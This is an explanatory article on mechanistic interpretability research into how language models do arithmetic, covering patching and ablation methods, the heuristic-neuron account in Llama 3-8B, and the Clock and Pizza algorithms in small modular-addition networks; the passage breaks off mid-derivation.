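# How language models do arithmetic: collections of heuristics or trigonometric algorithms

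## How a language model answers a sum in one step, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, a program picks one and appends it, and the network runs again. The network learns some skill at sums, along with grammar and geography, from training on a vast amount of ordinary writing, without a built-in calculator. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three openly available models on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1-8B, from Meta, got 98.0% right. Two older models from the research group EleutherAI, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, got 80.5% and 77.2%.

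Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a trained model's computation from its weights and internal values. In models that do arithmetic, they have found large sets of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. They have also found numbers represented as points on circles, which a network could add the way one adds angles. They disagree about which finding explains the arithmetic. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing how a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, gets from a prompt to an answer.

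### From the prompt to the answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses "226 - 68 =" as its running example, for which the correct continuation is 158. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units in which the model reads and writes. For Llama 3-8B, the four tokens here are 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J).

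That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as simply the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and both add to the stream:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

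Here $h^{l}$ is the stream at one token after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what attention adds, and $m^{l}$ is what the MLP adds. Llama 3-8B repeats the step 32 times.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer consists of separate heads, 32 in Llama 3-8B, and each head copies information from the stream at one token into the stream at a later one. Information never moves from a later token to an earlier one, so the stream at 226 cannot contain anything about 68. The stream at 68 could in principle hold the whole problem, since 226 and the minus sign come before it, and so could the stream at the equals sign, which comes last. The model predicts the next token from the stream at the equals sign, so its result has to end up there. After the last layer, a final matrix turns that stream into one logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. If 158 has the highest logit, the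 model answers correctly.

An MLP layer works on one token at a time and moves nothing between them. One can write its output as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_{i} n_i(h)\, v_i$$

Here $n_i(h)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is a fixed vector that the neuron scales by its activation and adds to the stream. Each of the 16,384 neurons in a GPT-J layer computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, using fixed input weights, to get its preactivation. A nonlinear function then turns the preactivation into $n_i(h)$. Each Llama neuron computes two such weighted sums, applies the nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the results together, but the sum over neurons has the same form.

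Both accounts of arithmetic rely on this sum. Because everything in the stream is added together and the final matrix is linear, one can calculate each neuron's direct effect on the answer (leaving aside a rescaling step). For example, if a neuron's output vector raises the logit of 158 by 0.2 per unit of activation, an activation of 3 adds 0.6 to that logit, whatever the other neurons do. Researchers can study the terms of the sum one by one to find out what makes each neuron active, or they can study the total and look for a geometric shape in the vector that thousands of neurons produce together.

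### Why the numbers are short and the answers immediate

Most of the studies use single-token numbers, which the model reads or writes as one unit. In Llama 3 these run from 0 to 999. The limit is lower in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark put it at 361 for numbers with a space in front, and Nikankin and colleagues put it at 520. The model calculates a single-token answer in one pass through the network. A longer answer would take a separate pass for each token, and an explanation would have to cover how the tokens fit together.

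The ban on written working has the same purpose, because a model that writes out its steps can store intermediate results in the text and read them back. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "mental math" for problems that a model solves with a one-token response and no explicit reasoning. Only that kind of arithmetic is discussed here.

The tokenizers of the Qwen and Gemma models split every number into single digits, and Nikankin and colleagues concede that an analysis of such models might reach different conclusions. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the tokenizer determines whether periodic structure emerges at all in models that learn addition from scratch. Researchers also tend to keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, so the circuits they find explain correct answers, and mistakes need separate experiments.

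### The tools

The most important tool is activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another. Nikankin and colleagues run Llama 3-8B on "21 + 17 =" and save what every component produces. Then they run it on "226 - 68 =" and, at one chosen component, put the saved output in place of the fresh one. If the component matters, 158 should lose probability and 38 should gain some. Their score for the effect amounts to

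$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(38)}{p_{\text{before}}(38)} + \frac{p_{\text{before}}(158)}{p_{\text{after}}(158)}\right) - 1$$

where $p$ is the probability of an answer before or after the patch. A patch that changes nothing scores 0. To take invented figures, a patch that lowers 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises 38 from 0.01 to 0.02 scores ½ × (2 + 1.5) − 1 = 0.75.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the direction of the patch matters. Putting values from a different problem into a correct run shows which components the answer needs, while putting correct values into a run on a different problem shows which are enough to restore the answer. The two tests can disagree. If either of two components can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.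 Real models contain such backups, though a backup usually makes up for only part of the loss. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies a related limitation. In an idealised model whose connections are linear apart from a constant, patching one site at a time cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of a class of cubic interactions between two sites, and with five sites the share is 71.4%. This is a particular concern when an answer comes from many small contributions, so the better experiments patch or remove whole groups of neurons together.

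Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the contribution to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 3 on arithmetic prompts and is 5 on "226 - 68 =". Zero ablation removes all 5 units, including a constant part that later layers may depend on for reasons unrelated to this sum. Mean ablation removes only the 2 units above the average. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

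Mean ablation also gives a way to grade a circuit, a small set of components that is supposed to account for a behaviour. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Nikankin and colleagues take the logit of the correct answer, divide it by the highest logit of any token, and call the result NL. The circuit's faithfulness is then

$$F = \frac{NL_{\text{circuit}} - NL_{\text{nothing}}}{NL_{\text{model}} - NL_{\text{nothing}}}$$

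where "nothing" means that every component is ablated. If the full model scores 1, the ablated one 0.2 and the circuit 0.84, faithfulness is 0.8. Their circuit for Llama 3-8B reaches 0.96 on average over the four operations. For addition it needs only six of the model's 1,024 attention heads, but it keeps the MLP layers whole, so the score by itself gives no clue to what those layers do. The word also has a second meaning in this literature: Mamidanna and colleagues use it for the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit still gets right.

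A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity from the stream. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and token position in Llama 3-8B, with 1,000 possible answers as its output. The probes could find the correct answer only at the last token, and only from layer 16 on. A successful probe proves that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so careful researchers also change the information and check whether the output changes accordingly.

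The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final matrix to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Mamidanna and colleagues used it on Llama 3-8B and saw the correct answer emerge clearly around layer 24, about eight layers after Nikankin's probes could detect it. The comparison is rough because Mamidanna's prompts had three numbers to combine and Nikankin's had two. The results are compatible because a probe can learn whatever format the middle layers use, while the lens detects an answer only once it is in the output format.

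The last tool comes from mathematics. One can write any function of a whole number, over a finite range, as a sum of waves that repeat with different periods. Evenness is a simple case. The function that is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi n}{2}\right)$$

which is a constant plus a single wave with period T = 2. A model's vector for the number $n$ is thousands of such functions side by side, one per entry, and a Fourier transform measures how much of each period they contain. Since the decomposition always exists, the interesting result is a sparse one, with most of the strength in a few periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark found this in GPT-J. They took the stream after the first layer for every number from 0 to 360, and the spectrum had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

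For each period T, the pair $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ places the number n on a circle. When researchers find such a pair in a model, they call it a Fourier feature. With T = 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share one point, so this circle encodes only the last digit. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, trained probes on Llama 3.1-8B to read the sum's position on such circles. For "8 + 5 =" and period 10, the probe's targets are the cosine and sine of 2π × 13/10, about −0.31 and 0.95.

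### What the accounts have in common

There is little dispute about where the calculation happens, and the basic picture comes from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023). *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* patched every attention and MLP layer of GPT-J, at every token, between pairs of questions with different operands. The effects were concentrated in the first MLP layer at the operands and, at the last token, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. Attention seems to bring the operands to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs turn them into a result.

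But the late MLPs might have mattered only because they too carry the operands. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of sums that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the operands should still have a large effect, while one that carries the result should have almost none. The late MLPs at the last token had accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale), but their share fell to 4.4% when the answer was held fixed. Attention kept roughly the same pattern. Three other models showed the same drop in the MLPs, which is hard to explain unless those layers produce something specific to the answer.

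Later work on Llama 3-8B locates the boundary more precisely. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) copied the stream at the last token from one three-digit addition into another. This never transferred the first problem's answer up to layer 16, and always did from layer 17 on. Zeroing all attention from layer 18 to the end left accuracy at 99.9% or more, but starting at layer 17 destroyed it. Mamidanna and colleagues instead removed as much communication between tokens as they could. For sums of three numbers, the model kept 99.5% of its correct answers when the last token could receive information from the others in just two layers, 15 and 16. They count layers from 0 and Yan counts from 1, so their layer 16 is Yan's layer 17, and the two studies agree on the last layer where attention is needed. Mamidanna and Nikankin also identify the same two heads, one that attends to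 the first operand and another that attends to the second.

Mamidanna's stripped-down model fails almost completely on word problems and Python code, which apparently need more communication between tokens than a bare sum does. Weak models may not have the relay. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found a clear division of labour between attention and MLPs in GPT-NeoX-20B, which adds well, but not in GPT-2 XL, which doesn't.

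Researchers still disagree about what the middle and late MLP layers compute once the operands have arrived. Nikankin and colleagues argue that these layers contain a large, unordered collection of heuristic neurons, each active for a simple pattern such as a result between 150 and 180, and that their small contributions add up to give the right answer the highest logit. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the layers receive each number as a helix, made up of several circles plus a straight line, and combine the angles of the two helices into the helix of the sum. In a third account, one pathway computes the rough size of the answer while another, in parallel, computes its exact last digit. All three would produce the flow of information that Stolfo and colleagues measured, so choosing between them requires examining the neurons and vectors themselves.

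## The case for a bag of heuristics

A child can answer 7 + 8 from memory, and 226 − 68 by a column-by-column procedure that works on any two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether language models memorise sums or learn a procedure. A model that had memorised sums could answer only a limited set of them, while one that had learned a procedure could handle pairs of numbers that weren't in its training text. The researchers concluded that the models do neither and rely on a large collection of heuristic neurons, which they call a bag of heuristics.

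They studied Llama 3-8B, the larger Llama 3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all without extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt contained only the problem, with no solved examples, and the operands ran from 0 to 300. Llama 3-8B got 97% of the additions and 96% of the subtractions right. The older models, Pythia and GPT-J, got only 30% and 23% of the additions right, and 4% and 9% of the subtractions. Kantamneni and Tegmark report much higher scores for these two models, but for operands below 100. All four models gave similar results in the main experiments, but most of the detailed evidence, and every example below, comes from Llama 3-8B.

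### From layers to neurons

Three attention heads in the Llama 3-8B circuit matter in all four operations. Two attend to the operands and one attends to the operator. Nikankin and colleagues blocked all earlier attention that could have brought information from other tokens to the attended token, and the circuit worked as well as before. So a head that attends to an operand, such as 68, delivers information about that operand alone, and the model combines the operands only at the equals sign.

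The first MLP layer already computes some useful features of the numbers. One neuron is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. The authors suggest that later layers combine these simple patterns into more complex ones.

The answer first becomes readable at layer 16, but it forms gradually over many layers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) repeated much of the analysis on three Llama models. Its probe for Llama 3-8B first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at 92% at layer 29.

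Nikankin and colleagues next patched one neuron at a time and measured the effect on the answer. Very few neurons had much effect. The team then kept the 200 most influential neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the rest with their average activations. Faithfulness stayed high, which shows that the chosen neurons are enough as a group.

That leaves 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation. On average, the sets for two operations share 54% of their union, or about 2,240 of the 3,200 neurons in each set. Nikankin and colleagues consider this overlap relatively low and treat each operation as having its own circuit.

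### What the neurons respond to

The paper treats each neuron as a small memory with a key and a value, an idea from Mor Geva and colleagues. The key is the neuron's set of input weights, and the value is its output vector.

To study the keys, the researchers measured each neuron's activation for every pair of operands and plotted it as a heat map with one operand on each axis. Many of the maps show recognisable patterns. A neuron that responds to the size of one operand produces a horizontal or vertical band, while one that responds to the size of the result produces a diagonal band. To study the values, the researchers applied the logit lens to the output vectors and listed the number tokens whose logits each vector raises most.

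In the clearest cases, a neuron's key and value match. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 activates when a sum is between 240 and 270, and the ten number tokens it raises most are 250 to 259. A subtraction neuron in layer 30 activates when the operands are equal, and it promotes 0 most strongly. The paper calls such neurons direct heuristics. Their activation depends on both operands, and their output vectors raise the logits of plausible answers.

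Indirect heuristics respond to a single operand, and their output vectors often encode features for later layers to use. For example, neuron 10226 in layer 16 is active when the operands of an addition are small. The tokens it raises most include 922, 169 and 322, which have no visible connection to small operands. A neuron in layer 17 responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Nine of its top ten tokens end in 2, so its vector seems to encode a property of the operands instead of promoting a sum.

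From the heat maps, Nikankin and colleagues drew up five types of heuristic:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | The first operand leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result matches a three-digit template | The hundreds digit is 1 and the ones digit is 2 |
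| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | 68 − 68 |
| Multi-result | The result belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Each type comes in many versions. For addition and subtraction, the intervals are 10, 30, 50 or 100 wide and start at regular steps, so they overlap. The divisors for the modulo type are 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15. Ten is missing because the remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, which the digit patterns already cover. The grid of versions is coarse, so a label may only approximate the range in which a neuron is active. In the paper's example, a neuron that is active for operands from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200".

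### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

Nikankin and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with neurons that are active for 226 − 68 = 158. One implements an indirect heuristic. It responds only to the second operand, when that number's remainder after division by 50 is between 5 and 25. The remainder for 68 is 18. Another neuron responds to results from 150 to 180 and raises the logits of those numbers. A third responds to results that end in 8.

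Between them, the two result neurons favour 158, 168 and 178 equally. A further neuron for results between 130 and 160 would break the tie. In the table below, the sizes of the votes are invented, and so is the choice of that last neuron:

| Candidate | Neuron for 150–180 | Neuron for 130–160 | Neuron for "ends in 8" | Total added to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 168 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
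| 148 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 155 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 258 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correct answer's logit is only 0.3 higher. Since probabilities depend exponentially on logits, this makes 158 about 1.35 times as likely as 168, which is far too small a margin. But the leads from separate groups of neurons add up, so twenty such groups would give a lead of 6 and make 158 about 400 times as likely as 168. In this way, many weak and imprecise neurons can together produce a confident answer.

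The authors describe the combination as unordered because the order of the votes doesn't change the total. That description fits the direct heuristics well but the indirect ones less well. An indirect neuron in layer 16 affects the answer largely by changing what neurons in later layers do, so the order matters there.

### Sorting the neurons into types

A few well-chosen neurons would prove little, so Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that compares every important neuron with every heuristic. One of their examples is neuron 2850 in layer 29, which they test for "the result is between 150 and 180" in addition. The procedure is as follows:

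1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of operands.
2. If the heuristic is a direct one, use the logit lens to find how much the neuron's output vector raises each number. Multiply the activation for each pair by the logit of that pair's correct answer. This gives the neuron's contribution to the right answer. For an indirect heuristic, use the activation alone.
3. List the problems that fit the heuristic. With operands from 0 to 300, there are 5,146 additions with a result between 150 and 180.
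4. List the same number of problems, here 5,146, for which the neuron has the highest values.
5. Calculate the overlap between the lists.

If $H$ is the list of problems that fit the heuristic and $T$ is the list of the neuron's top problems, the neuron gets the label when

$$\frac{|H \cap T|}{|H|} \geq 0.6$$

In the example, at least 3,088 problems must appear on both lists. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic. Many have several labels. For instance, the neuron that promotes 250 to 259 counts as a range heuristic for two intervals and as a digit pattern for results with 5 in the tens place.

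Nobody knows the true labels, so the authors chose the threshold of 0.6 by inspecting neurons and weighing false matches against missed ones. This threshold is much stricter for some heuristics than for others. About 6% of all additions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron with no pattern would score about 0.06 on that heuristic. The same neuron would score 0.5 on "the first operand is even", because half of all additions fit, so a mild preference for even numbers would be enough to reach the threshold. The 91% probably includes some neurons that match their labels very well and others that match them only weakly.

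Naganna and colleagues applied the same procedure and threshold to a narrower group of neurons, those that matter for bare sums, word problems and Python code alike. In Llama 3-8B, the procedure labeled 594 of 784 such neurons for addition (76%) and 761 of 803 for subtraction (95%). In Llama 3.2-1B, the smallest model, it labeled 61% of those for addition. Nearly four in five of the labels for bare additions in Llama 3-8B concern the result, and the rest concern the operands.

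They also classified each neuron separately in the three formats. For addition, 54% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same heuristic types in all three, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. For subtraction, the figures were 24% and 1%. The labels are therefore far from arbitrary, but for many neurons they depend partly on the problem's wording.

### What happens without the neurons

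A label describes when a neuron is active but doesn't prove that the model needs it. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model needs these neurons by removing them in two ways.

In one experiment, researchers disabled all the neurons labeled with a given heuristic, one heuristic at a time, by setting their activations to zero. For each heuristic, they tested the model on 100 problems that fit it and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had previously answered correctly. For example, 226 − 68 fits "the first operand is even" but not "the first operand is odd". If the neurons contribute only where their pattern applies, disabling them should reduce accuracy mainly on the problems that fit.

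On average, accuracy fell more on problems that fit the missing heuristic than on the others. For addition problems, it fell to 56% on those that fit and 86% on the others. For subtraction, it fell to 64% and 88%. Across all four operations, the authors report that accuracy on problems that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

The drop might seem small if these neurons do the arithmetic. The paper offers two explanations. Some neurons are inactive on problems that their heuristic ought to cover, so removing them has no effect there. Each problem also depends on several unrelated heuristics, so the others still support the right answer when one is missing. Both explanations are plausible. The loss on problems that don't fit the heuristics may occur because many neurons have more than one label. Zero ablation may also have done some unrelated damage.

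The other experiment addressed the backup problem by removing several heuristics together. For each problem the model answered correctly, the researchers used the operands and the true result to work out which heuristics should apply. For 226 − 68, these would include "the result is between 150 and 180" and "the result ends in 8". They removed the neurons with the highest classification scores for those heuristics, up to a fixed number per layer. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from those whose heuristics don't apply to the problem.

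In all four models, removing the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the others, and the effect was larger in Llama 3-70B than in Pythia or GPT-J. The random neurons also came from the important ones, which rules out the possibility that any damage on this scale would ruin the model's arithmetic. The result also shows that the labels can be used to predict which neurons a problem needs from its numbers alone. Naganna and colleagues likewise found that removing their shared neurons did severe damage, while removing random sets of the same size did little.

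But the experiment is weaker evidence for the bag of heuristics than it first appears, because the classification of direct heuristics already takes into account how much a neuron raises the logit of the correct answer. On almost any account of how the model calculates, removing the neurons that score highest for 158 should lower accuracy on problems whose answer is 158. It is harder to show that these neurons are independent rules rather than the output stage of a shared calculation, and testing this requires examining their inputs. The prompt doesn't contain the result, so a neuron that is active when the result ends in 8 must depend on some combination of the operands, and labeling the neuron doesn't explain how the model computes that combination.

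### The heuristics during training

The heuristics in a finished model might have replaced some earlier method. To look for one, Nikankin and colleagues analysed copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had published from different stages of training. They examined copies at intervals of 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic performance, to the final copy at step 143,000.

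The researchers first checked when the final model's heuristic neurons appeared during training. At each checkpoint, they counted how many of these neurons already had the same label as in the final model. The share grew gradually from the earliest checkpoint to the last.

Each earlier copy also had heuristic neurons that were no longer classed as such in the final model. To find out how much these mattered, the researchers measured the circuit's faithfulness twice, once with all of that copy's heuristic neurons and once with only those it shared with the final model. The shared neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average, so the model relied mainly on heuristics it would keep, though the temporary ones also contributed.

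Finally, Nikankin and colleagues repeated the removal experiment at every stage of training, with 50 correctly answered problems for each operation. If the model had used another method early in training, it should still have answered correctly without the heuristics. But removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics matched the problem left accuracy close to zero at every stage, while removing the same number of random heuristic neurons did much less harm. On their project page, they conclude that another mechanism based on an algorithm is "unlikely".

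This conclusion applies to Pythia only from step 23,000 on, because the experiments don't cover earlier steps. It may not hold for better models. Even the fully trained Pythia gets 70% of the additions wrong, so it is not the best model in which to look for a reliable method.

### Neither memory nor algorithm

The case against memorisation is strong. If the model had stored individual sums, one would expect neurons that respond to particular pairs of numbers. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found respond to whole classes of problems, often thousands at a time, and each problem activates many of them. There are also 90,601 additions with operands from 0 to 300, far more than the 3,200 important neurons. Still, the researchers describe the heuristics themselves as memorised rules and place the mechanism somewhere between memorising and calculating.

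"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" gives three reasons to think the model doesn't use an algorithm. The heuristics are of unrelated types and don't appear to form a single coherent procedure. The training experiments revealed no other mechanism. The model also makes mistakes, which the paper traces mainly to heuristics giving too little support to the correct answer, whereas a true algorithm should in theory work for every pair of numbers. The paper suggests that, if this account is right, improving arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture, and adjusting the activations of a trained model may not be enough.

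The argument from mistakes is the least convincing of these, since a model that carried out a correct procedure with imprecise numbers would make mistakes too. The authors found no such procedure, but they could find only what their categories allowed them to see. In their discussion of limitations, they warn that researchers often impose human abstractions on models, and they acknowledge that their own definitions of the heuristics have this weakness.

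One of the paper's examples shows how much the choice of categories can matter. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 is labeled "the result is a multiple of 8" for subtraction. The ten numbers it promotes most are 192, 384, 288, 576, 336, 672, 96, 224, 608 and 768. All ten are multiples of 16, and eight are multiples of 48. The neuron evidently follows a more specific pattern than its label describes, but the list of heuristics had no category that fit it better.

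The 9% of neurons without a label have a clear effect on the answer, but their heat maps show no pattern that the researchers could recognise. Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons might also count as part of the bag if researchers understood what they respond to. That may be true, but if even a neuron with no recognisable pattern can count as a heuristic, it is hard to say what evidence would refute the account. The account still seems to be a hypothesis, and Yonatan Belinkov, a co-author, calls it the "bag of heuristic hypothesis" in the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*.

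Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models use Fourier features to add, which is evidence for a more mathematical mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues consider that finding significant but incomplete. It came from addition in models with extra training on arithmetic, and they argue that ordinary models also use many other features, along with heuristics that depend on all of these. On this view, Fourier features are among the inputs to the heuristics. This makes sense for several types of heuristic. A neuron for results that end in 8 has a pattern with period 10, and one for remainders after division by 5 has a pattern with period 5. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 has no period, so it also needs information about size.

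They are similarly cautious about small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They accept that mathematical algorithms emerge in such networks, but say it is unclear whether the finding extends to large general-purpose models or to other operations.

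## How small networks learned to add with angles

On a 12-hour clock, seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. One can work this out by adding angles. Each hour covers 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers, dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder.

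Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that a small transformer can learn to add in this way without any instruction. They trained a network only on sums modulo 113, in which 100 + 50 gives 37. The one-layer network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The numbers were arbitrary symbols, so the network could learn only from the sums that 57 comes after 56.

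### The Clock algorithm

Researchers now call the network's procedure the Clock algorithm. It has three steps:

1. The embedding turns each operand into a point on a circle. The number $a$ becomes $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and $b$ becomes $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, so the period is T = 113/k.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into the point for the sum, using the angle-addition identities:

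$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output matrices compare that point with the point for every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score in the last step is highest when $c$ is the correct answer, because the remaining angle is then zero. For 8 + 7 on the 12-hour clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

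The middle step is the difficult one because the network has to multiply a value that depends on $a$ by a value that depends on $b$. In the last step, it only has to multiply by constants such as $\cos(wc)$, which the output weights can store.

### Why one circle is not enough

With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, and the correct answer beats the next best by 1 − cos(3.2°), or about 0.0015. A different $k$ changes which numbers are neighbours but leaves the gap the same. The solution is to add up the scores from several circles:

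$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answers, 16 places away in either direction, would score 2.59. The correct answer would then lead by 2.41, compared with 0.0015 on a single circle.

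McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of circles needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four randomly chosen circles are enough for at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4 when the modulus is 113. They note that networks can also learn to use a single circle but rarely do.

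### The evidence for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues first took a Fourier transform of the embedding and found that almost all its strength lay in six frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these. This describes only how the network represents numbers, so the researchers also examined the computation.

The Clock algorithm requires the MLP layer to produce a cosine and a sine of $w(a+b)$ for each of the five frequencies, and the output weights to use exactly those ten quantities. Consistent with this, ten directions accounted for nearly all of the map from neurons to logits. Along each direction, the matching cosine or sine of the sum explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the MLP's activations.

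Interventions gave the same result. The researchers measured the network's loss, which falls as the network gives correct answers more probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Keeping only those frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the logits was mostly noise. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple, single-frequency trigonometric formulas didn't change accuracy. Few circuits in interpretability research have such complete support, though later work has questioned how the network carries out the middle step.

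### From memorising to generalising

The network learned this algorithm during training. It soon got every sum in the training data right, but for thousands of epochs, or passes through that data, it failed on new sums. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished circuit to study what had happened before the jump. At each stage of training, they measured the loss with only the five key frequencies and again with those frequencies removed. Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training sums without using the key frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its performance on new sums hardly changed. The jump came in the final phase, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers.

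The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps shrinking a network's weights. Weight decay favours the trigonometric circuit because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, their networks never moved from memorisation to the trigonometric circuit.

More recent studies confirm that a network's performance can hide a good deal of its structure. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks without attention on sums modulo 97 and deliberately made 30% of the training answers wrong. The networks got only 0.4% of new sums right. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with ideal waves, using the main frequency and phase (the wave's starting angle) read from those weights. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% right. In *Flat Loss, Evolving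 Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found that networks' accuracy on new sums rose from zero to above 90% while their training loss varied by less than 8%.

Swaroop's result further weakens the argument that mistakes rule out an algorithm in language models.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how waves emerge during training through a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. The neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest, and whose input and output phases happen to match best, grows fastest and crowds out the others. The frequency the neuron ends up with therefore depends on chance.

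### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can perform because the weights a head gives to tokens depend on the tokens themselves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add the two operands' embeddings. The network still learned addition modulo 59 perfectly, using a method they named the Pizza algorithm.

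It begins with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two operands' points:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(wa)+\cos(wb),\ \sin(wa)+\sin(wb)\big)$$

The standard formulas for adding two cosines or two sines turn this into

$$\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The direction of the midpoint depends on half the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 7 is at 225 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, is on the opposite side, at 45 degrees. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name comes from.

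To finish, the network must double the angle without multiplying its inputs. Write $s$ for $w(a+b)/2$ and $d$ for $w(a-b)/2$, so that the midpoint is $(\cos d\cos s,\ \cos d\sin s)$. Taking absolute values and subtracting gives

$$|\cos d\cos s| - |\cos d\sin s| = |\cos d|\,\big(|\cos s|-|\sin s|\big) \approx |\cos d|\cos(2s)$$

The approximation is rough (at 30 degrees it gives 0.37 where the true value is 0.5), but it has the right shape. The same trick with axes turned by 45 degrees produces the sine. Since $2s = w(a+b)$, comparing the result with each candidate as before gives

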